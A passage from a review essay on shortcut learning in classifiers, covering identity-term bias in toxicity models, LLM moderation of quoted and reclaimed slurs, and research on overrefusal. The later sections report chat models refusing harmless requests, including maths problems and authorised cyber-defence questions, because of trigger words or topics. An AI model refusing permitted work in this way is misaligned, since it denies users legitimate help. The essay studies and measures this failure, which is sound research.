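- If both favour "yes" but the preference has not grown much, it pushes towards "no".
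- In all other cases, it leaves the answer alone.

Sakib and colleagues found that in most wrong answers of this type, the layers favoured the correct answer but the model generated a different one. We'd expect this if a network represents the right distinction but its output doesn't follow it. The first rule may therefore help, even though it reinforces what the layers already favour.

The method corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. It fixed 19.8% of the errors that depended on the gender word, but only 4.9% of those that occurred with either gender. A uniform push towards the correct answer fixed about 14% of each type, so the gender-dependent errors were not just easier to reverse.

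Even so, most of the reliance on gender remained. The share of answers that changed with the gender word fell only from 25.1% to 21.5%, and it rose for two of the 16 diseases. Unused context can explain some of these errors, but there is no evidence from this method that it explains most of them. Sakib and colleagues tested only models with 7 or 8 billion weights, and only on medical or biomedical texts.

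### Finding shortcuts automatically

*UNMASK* describes a way to find shortcuts before correcting them. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. The method keeps the patterns that are associated with a particular label in two separate parts of the data. Another language model then edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's probability for the associated label falls, the classifier was relying on the pattern or on something else the edit removed.

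These edits are the reverse of counterfactual training examples, because they change the shortcut and keep the label. They show that a correlation in the data does not always become a shortcut in the model. In MultiNLI, pairs with "always" or "every" in the first sentence and "never" or "no" in the second are strongly associated with the contradiction label, but neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on this pattern. Of the ten patterns the method selected, BERT relied on nine and RoBERTa on six.

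For film reviews, the method found several words that predicted the label well, but no sign that BERT relied on any of them. *UNMASK* takes this as a success, since the task is about sentiment words. The result may also depend on the kind of edit, because replacing "wonderful" with another word of praise should hardly affect even a classifier that judges reviews entirely by single words.

Developers can use the patterns the method finds to form balanced groups for last-layer retraining. On CivilComments, six of the ten patterns contained identity words, together covering six of the dataset's eight identities. Retraining with these patterns raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, about the same as in earlier work that used human identity labels. As in that work, we can learn little from worst-group accuracy about how the model handles harmless comments.

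RoBERTa started lower than BERT on this measure, at 55.7%, although it did far better on HANS. More pretraining had evidently helped with word order but not with identity terms. Last-layer retraining was the best remedy on CivilComments but did not improve BERT's accuracy on language inference. The largest gain on language inference came from training the classifier together with a simple model given only the shortcuts, so that the classifier gains less from learning them itself. This raised BERT's score on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

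### Who names the shortcut, and where the errors go

Weights, deletion and the importance penalty all need a list of shortcut words. A simple classifier can suggest candidates, as it did for the Gab posts, but a person has to decide which of its heavily weighted words are shortcuts. To write counterfactual examples, a person has to know which words rightly decide the label. These examples are easier to write for reviews than for toxicity, because "boring" has an antonym and most slurs don't.

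Example selection, automatic discovery and steering don't require anyone to name the shortcut in advance. Automatic discovery can still miss shortcuts such as a writing style or a topic, because they may not fit into a short true-or-false program. Steering doesn't identify the shortcut, so developers can't tell from its corrections which word to test next.

Some remedies reduce one kind of error but increase another. Deleting identity terms made the classifier miss 40% of hateful Gab posts, up from 33%. Training alongside a shortcut-only model had a similar effect on CivilComments. *UNMASK* compared two versions of this remedy, one using its own patterns and one using the ten single words most closely associated with a label, all of them insults. With *UNMASK*'s patterns, which include identity words, BERT was more accurate on harmless comments and less accurate on toxic ones for each of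 the eight identities.

Training a classifier to rely less on some words can also make it rely too much on others. After Kennedy and colleagues penalised the identity terms, "poisoned", "blamed" and "infection" became more important to the classifier. They take this as a sign that it had learned from the context, and such words do occur in dehumanising language. But "alive" and "stayed" also entered the 20 most important words, with "stayed" rising 5,606 places. Neither is a plausible sign of hate, and a test built around 25 identity terms can't easily show whether the classifier now overreacts to "stayed".

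## Whether large language models still judge by single words

Platforms increasingly give a large language model a written policy and ask whether a comment breaks it, instead of training a classifier on labelled comments. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) connects this change with the deprecation of Perspective, the Jigsaw service whose first version gave harmless comments containing "gay" toxicity scores that were too high. A model used this way doesn't have to fit a lopsided set of toxicity labels, and its pretraining text contains far more harmless uses of "gay" than the 270 or so comments available to Jigsaw's early classifier. If a shortage of counterexamples caused most of the error, the error should have largely disappeared by now.

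### What older classifiers got wrong

*HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) measures errors of this kind with 3,728 short English sentences, grouped into 29 tests. Eighteen tests contain different forms of hate, such as threats, slurs and misspelled insults. The other 11 contain harmless sentences worded as closely as possible to hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" for "I hate immigrants". Most sentences come from templates with a slot for one of seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five annotators checked every sentence, and the researchers kept only those that at least four annotators labelled as intended.

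The table shows how often two BERT classifiers, trained on different datasets, and the Perspective of 2020 gave the right label.

| Test | Example | BERT classifiers | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open hate | "I hate [group]" | 88.6%, 90.7% | 98.6% |
| Neutral mention of a group | "I live with two [group]" | 20.6%, 58.7% | 84.1% |
| Praise for a group | "I love [group]" | 21.7%, 52.9% | 54.0% |
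| Negated hate | "No [group] deserves to die" | 12.8%, 12.0% | 3.8% |
| Hate quoted in order to condemn it | "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful" | 26.6%, 32.9% | 15.6% |
| Reclaimed slurs | – | 39.5%, 33.3% | 28.4% |

By 2020, Perspective left most neutral mentions of a group unflagged, but it flagged nearly every hateful statement that was negated or quoted. An identity term next to a hostile word was enough to trigger a flag, even when the rest of the sentence reversed the meaning. Classifying these sentences correctly requires the same kind of feature interaction as classifying "not bad".

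*Necessity and Sufficiency for Explaining Text Classifiers* (Balkır, Nejadgholi and colleagues, 2022) measured the influence of the identity term separately. It applied necessity and sufficiency, which Joshi and colleagues had applied to true labels, to a classifier's decisions. Necessity is how much a flag depends on the word, and sufficiency is how far the word alone is enough to cause one. In "I hate women", a perfect hate speech classifier should give "women" high necessity, because "I hate oranges" is not hate speech, and low sufficiency, because mentioning women is not hateful.

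To estimate the two scores, they blanked out random sets of words and had a language model fill the gaps. They always blanked out the identity term to estimate necessity and always kept it to estimate sufficiency. They had fine-tuned the language model only on harmless text, because a general model might put an insult next to "Muslims" and the classifier would then react to the insult.

They did this for six BERT classifiers. In five of them, "Muslims" had a sufficiency between 0.74 and 0.88, and these classifiers flagged 78% to 96% of HateCheck's neutral and positive sentences about Muslims. In the sixth, the sufficiency was 0.41 and 22% of these sentences were flagged. For "women", sufficiency ranged from 0.21, with 2% of the harmless sentences flagged, to 0.71, with 36% flagged. Across all twelve combinations of classifier and group, sufficiency and the false positive rate correlate at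 about 0.95. This is partly because the sufficiency test itself puts the identity term into harmless text. It is more telling that the same classifier could treat "Muslims" as proof of hate and "women" as almost irrelevant. The network was the same for both words, so the difference must come from its training data.

Low necessity was associated with the opposite mistake. The classifier with the lowest necessity for both terms flagged 37% of the sentences containing abuse aimed at objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower".

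### Changing only the group

In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four current language models from Chinese developers on the 421 HateCheck templates that exist for all seven groups, of which 325 are hateful and 96 harmless. Only the name of the group changes within a template, so any difference between a model's decisions on that template must come from the name. They ran the test in September 2026 and asked each model for a label and a reason for every sentence.

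In the table, accuracy is the average of a model's accuracy on hateful HateCheck sentences and its accuracy on harmless ones. The last column compares how often a model missed hateful sentences about women with how often it missed the same sentences about the other six groups.

| Model | Accuracy | Hateful templates where the group changed the decision | Extra misses for women |
|---|---|---|---|
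| Hy4 Preview | 95.9% | 10.5% | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek Flash | 96.6% | 6.2% | 4.4 points |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 96.5% | 2.2% | 1.6 points |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 95.3% | 0.9% | no clear difference |

A single word still decides some cases, up to about 34 of the 325 hateful templates for Hy4. But many of these errors are the reverse of the one Jigsaw reported in 2018, because the models failed to flag hateful sentences about women. Hy4 missed even "Women are just so sickening", though it flagged the same sentence about every other group.

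The models' reasons also changed with the group. Hy4 described "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike of one individual, but described the same sentence about trans people as aversion to a group. Of the 30 templates it missed for women, 22 showed this contrast. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its decision, but the pattern is regular enough to suggest that the word "women" makes a personal reading more likely.

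Sometimes that reading is defensible. "That woman" is an ordinary way to refer to somebody, while "that trans person" draws attention to the group. A threat against "that woman" is therefore weaker evidence of hatred towards women than the same threat against "that trans person" is of hatred towards trans people. This is the argument from default meanings again, and it may justify some of the reversals, but not the one for the sentence about women being sickening.

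Wang and Song then added HateCheck's own definition of hate speech to the prompt. The definition names sex as a protected characteristic, yet the gap for women only fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points in Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 in DeepSeek, and neither change was statistically significant. The definition covers national and ethnic origin but doesn't name immigrants. Hy4's extra misses for immigrants rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points, and its stated reasons sometimes included the fact that immigrants were not listed in the definition.

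The old error has become rare on HateCheck. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. Part of this gap, which resembles the 2018 pattern, comes from reclaimed slurs. HateCheck includes them only for some groups, and 8 of GLM's 13 mistakes about Black people involved them. On identical templates, the gap shrank to 3.6 points.

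We'd expect this improvement if pretraining makes hostility easy to detect from the model's representation. The models may also have improved because they were trained on HateCheck, which has been public since 2020. Its sentences are also short and explicit, unlike many real comments.

### Quoted and reclaimed slurs

Someone who writes that a slur has four letters, or that a politician said it, mentions the word without using it. Philosophers call the difference the use–mention distinction. It matters for moderation because people who reply to hateful comments often repeat part of them.

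Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, paired hateful statements with replies that experts had written to counter them. GPT-4 mistook 20% of the replies for uses of hateful language rather than mentions of it. When asked directly whether a text was hate speech, it wrongly flagged 8.9% of the replies, compared with 20% for Perspective's toxicity score. In a similar test with misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of the replies. Over both tests, it flagged 15.8% of the replies it had mistaken for uses and 4.5% of those it had recognised as mentions. Some replies may be harder to understand, which would cause both mistakes. But prompts that taught the distinction between use and mention reduced the errors, so confusing the two was probably part of the cause.

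Models newer than GPT-4 do better but have not solved the problem. In Wang and Song's audit, MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of the 173 HateCheck sentences that quote hate to condemn it. It got 84% right, compared with 16% for Perspective in 2020. In its explanations, MiniMax identified the words as a quotation but still counted them against the sentence. It either gave the context too little weight or applied a stricter rule under which repeating a slur is an offence in itself, and the wrong labels don't show which.

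Reclaimed slurs are harder still, because the same sentence can be friendly or hostile depending on who wrote it. Chance and Chang tested eight language models and moderation systems, most of them from 2024, on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. They compared the answers with the majority view of annotators from the communities concerned. Agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 for chance, 1 for perfect agreement), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30. Always answering "reclaimed" would have been right for about 59% of the posts. Only GPT-4o and OpenAI's moderation model did better than that, and only when definitions were added to the prompt.

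The models may not be to blame for all of this. Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), who collected the labels for *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, found that the annotators hardly agreed with each other. On a scale similar to kappa, their agreement was 0.06 for the n-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.21 for the b-word. No system can reliably match a majority label when annotators are this divided. In judging whether a use was reclaimed, the annotators also assumed that the writer belonged to the targeted group, but the models were apparently not told to assume this.

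One result depends less on the labels. When Chance and Chang told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language breaks no rule, its estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts and 0.06 for derogatory ones. ShieldGemma made some use of context, but about half of the drop for reclaimed posts came from generally scoring posts with slurs lower. Balancing the training data had a similar effect on Perspective's scores for "gay".

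### Refusal as a learned classification

A chat model also acts as a classifier when it answers or refuses a request. During safety training, developers show it harmful requests followed by refusals, and each example strengthens the link between refusing and everything in the request. The model can then refuse a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, which is called overrefusal.

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, give the example of a user who asks for help with a fake testimonial video. Only the deception is harmful, but training also attaches refusal to "can you help me" and to making a video. They call such harmless parts refusal triggers. Developers usually try to prevent this by mixing in harmless requests with proper answers:

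loss = α × loss on harmful requests + (1 − α) × loss on harmless requests

At α = 1 the model trains on refusals alone, as in the toy case without counterexamples.

To extract the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful training request to remove the harmful intent and keep everything else. For instance, a request about breaking into an office filing cabinet became one about opening it legally. They kept a rewrite only if GPT-4o answered it. GPT-4o then wrote three more versions, each further from the original than the last. The table shows how often a version of Llama 3 without safety training refused these harmless requests before and after fine-tuning.

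| Harmless request | Before | Refusals only (α = 1) | Harmless examples added (α = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extracted trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71.4% |
| Same content, new wording | 3.2% | 100% | 70.6% |
| One detail may be missing | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64.3% |
| Several details may be missing | 2.0% | 96.4% | 45.4% |

The middle column is weak evidence about triggers, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its training data by refusing everything. In the last column, which is better evidence, the model was more likely to refuse harmless requests that shared more content with harmful ones. Changing only the wording made almost no difference, so the model was reacting to the topics and actions in a request more than to its exact words.

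Xue and colleagues also compared a Llama 2 model's internal states for ordinary chat requests with its states for the triggers nearest to each request, averaging the similarity over the later layers. The requests that the model refused were closer to the triggers than the requests it answered.

Their remedy is to use the triggers as the harmless examples. They compared 248 such examples with about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a standard training set.

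| Share of requests | Before safety training | 22,000 general examples | 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat requests refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| School maths problems refused | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

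A few well-chosen counterexamples worked far better than many unrelated ones. Jigsaw similarly found that articles chosen for their identity terms reduced bias, while random articles didn't. The refusal rates still ended up higher than they started, although the paper's text describes them as lower.

However, the maths problems don't fit the explanation. The model trained on general examples refused nearly all of them, even though they share no obvious content with harmful requests. It seems to have refused almost anything that didn't look like its harmless training examples, which is a cruder failure than reacting to triggers.

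Reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a reward for refusing or answering correctly, gives a cleaner comparison because the refusals were concentrated on requests that resemble harmful ones. With general examples, the model refused no maths problems and only 6.7% of ordinary requests, but 98.5% of the harmless requests that look harmful. Matched examples lowered the last figure to 57.1%.

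### The effect of one word

In *Which Words a Model Fears*, Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) measured how much a single word contributes to a refusal in eight open models with up to 27 billion weights. They took prompts that all eight models had answered and added to the end one word associated with harm but unrelated to the prompt. The refusal rate rose in every model, by 10 to 49 percentage points.

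In one of these models, Qwen3.5-4B, refusals still rose by 33 points when the researchers looked only at cases where the model could pick out the misplaced word in a separate chat. This seems to fit the third view, since the model can tell that the word doesn't belong and refuses anyway. A further test makes that interpretation less clear. The researchers took the ten words that shifted the model's internal state most towards refusal, mostly sexual terms, slurs and words for violent crimes, and added them to harmless requests that the model almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 points more than with neutral words, and in 98.6% of the refusals the model responded to the added word as part of the request. A person might also wonder what the sender wanted if an ordinary question ended with a slur.

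Replacing words is therefore a fairer test than adding them. In harmless prompts that a model had refused, Zhang and colleagues replaced one ordinary word with a synonym that had no harmful associations. Refusals fell by 3 to 28 points, depending on the model, while replacing a word that had little effect on the model's state changed them by at most 2 points. Language models judged that the requests kept their meaning. If they were right, the drop measures how much the tested models relied on the word itself. The models still refused many prompts after the replacement, so the word was seldom the whole cause.

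The eight models differ in which words affect them. The other seven models' word rankings correlated with Qwen3.5-4B's at between 0.36 and 0.76. Still, of the tens of thousands of words tested, 60 were in the top 1% for all eight models.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) measured how often three models from 2024 refused real requests. The 2,390 prompts came from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers, so every prompt had a legitimate purpose. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts overall, 30.5% of those with attack terms such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of the others.

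That comparison makes single words look more important than they were. The models were mostly responding to how much a request resembled an attack. The three percentages imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained a listed term, and that these account for roughly 38 of the 291 refusals. The other 87% of refusals were for prompts with no listed term. Attack terms and claims of authorisation together predicted refusals barely better than chance (an AUC of 0.57), while a numerical summary of the whole prompt's meaning predicted them well (0.83).

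The models also made poor use of context that should have helped. They refused 21.8% of the prompts in which the students said they had permission, compared with 11.6% of the rest. Attackers make the same claim, so a model may have learned to treat it as a warning sign.

### Missing counterexamples or deliberate caution

Developers may want a model to refuse some harmless requests. If they consider answering a harmful request nine times as bad as refusing a harmless one, the model should refuse whenever the chance of harm is above 10%. Even a model that judged every probability correctly would then refuse all requests just above that threshold, although about nine in ten of them are harmless.

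This kind of caution can't explain all the errors above. Swapping a word for its synonym hardly changes the chance that a request is harmful, so it should matter only for requests very close to the threshold. No sensible threshold would lead a model to refuse 96% of school maths problems, and 248 suitable examples removed almost all of those refusals. Missing counterexamples explain these errors better.

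In Xue and colleagues' reinforcement learning experiment, the matched examples reduced refusals of requests that only look harmful from 98.5% to 57.1%, but they also raised the share of harmful requests answered on one test from 8.2% to 25.3%. A developer who fears misuse might reasonably prefer the model that refuses more.

More training data would help even less with the security prompts. A defender and an attacker can use exactly the same words to ask how a piece of malware survives a restart. Adding harmless examples of that question to the training data would lower the model's estimate of harm for everyone who asks it, but wouldn't teach the model to tell the defender from the attacker. How often a model refuses then depends largely on how cautious its developer wants it to be. In the competition data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5% of prompts, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%.

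When the text makes the meaning clear, a model can catch most harmful requests while refusing few harmless ones. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained a guardrail, a separate model that checks requests before they reach a chat model. The guardrail writes the best case for a harmless reading and the best case for a harmful one, then compares them to decide whether to flag the request. They tested it on XSTest, which has 250 harmless requests with alarming words, such as "kill" for ending a computer process, and 200 harmful requests for comparison. It wrongly flagged 4.8% of the harmless requests and missed 3% of the harmful ones.

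The same guardrail wrongly flagged 38.5% of the harmless requests in AEGIS2.0, another safety dataset. A version that Islam and colleagues trained on AEGIS2.0's labels flagged only 13.5%. Much of the difference probably comes from the two datasets' different standards for what counts as harmful, so even a model that understood every request perfectly would make "errors" on one of them.
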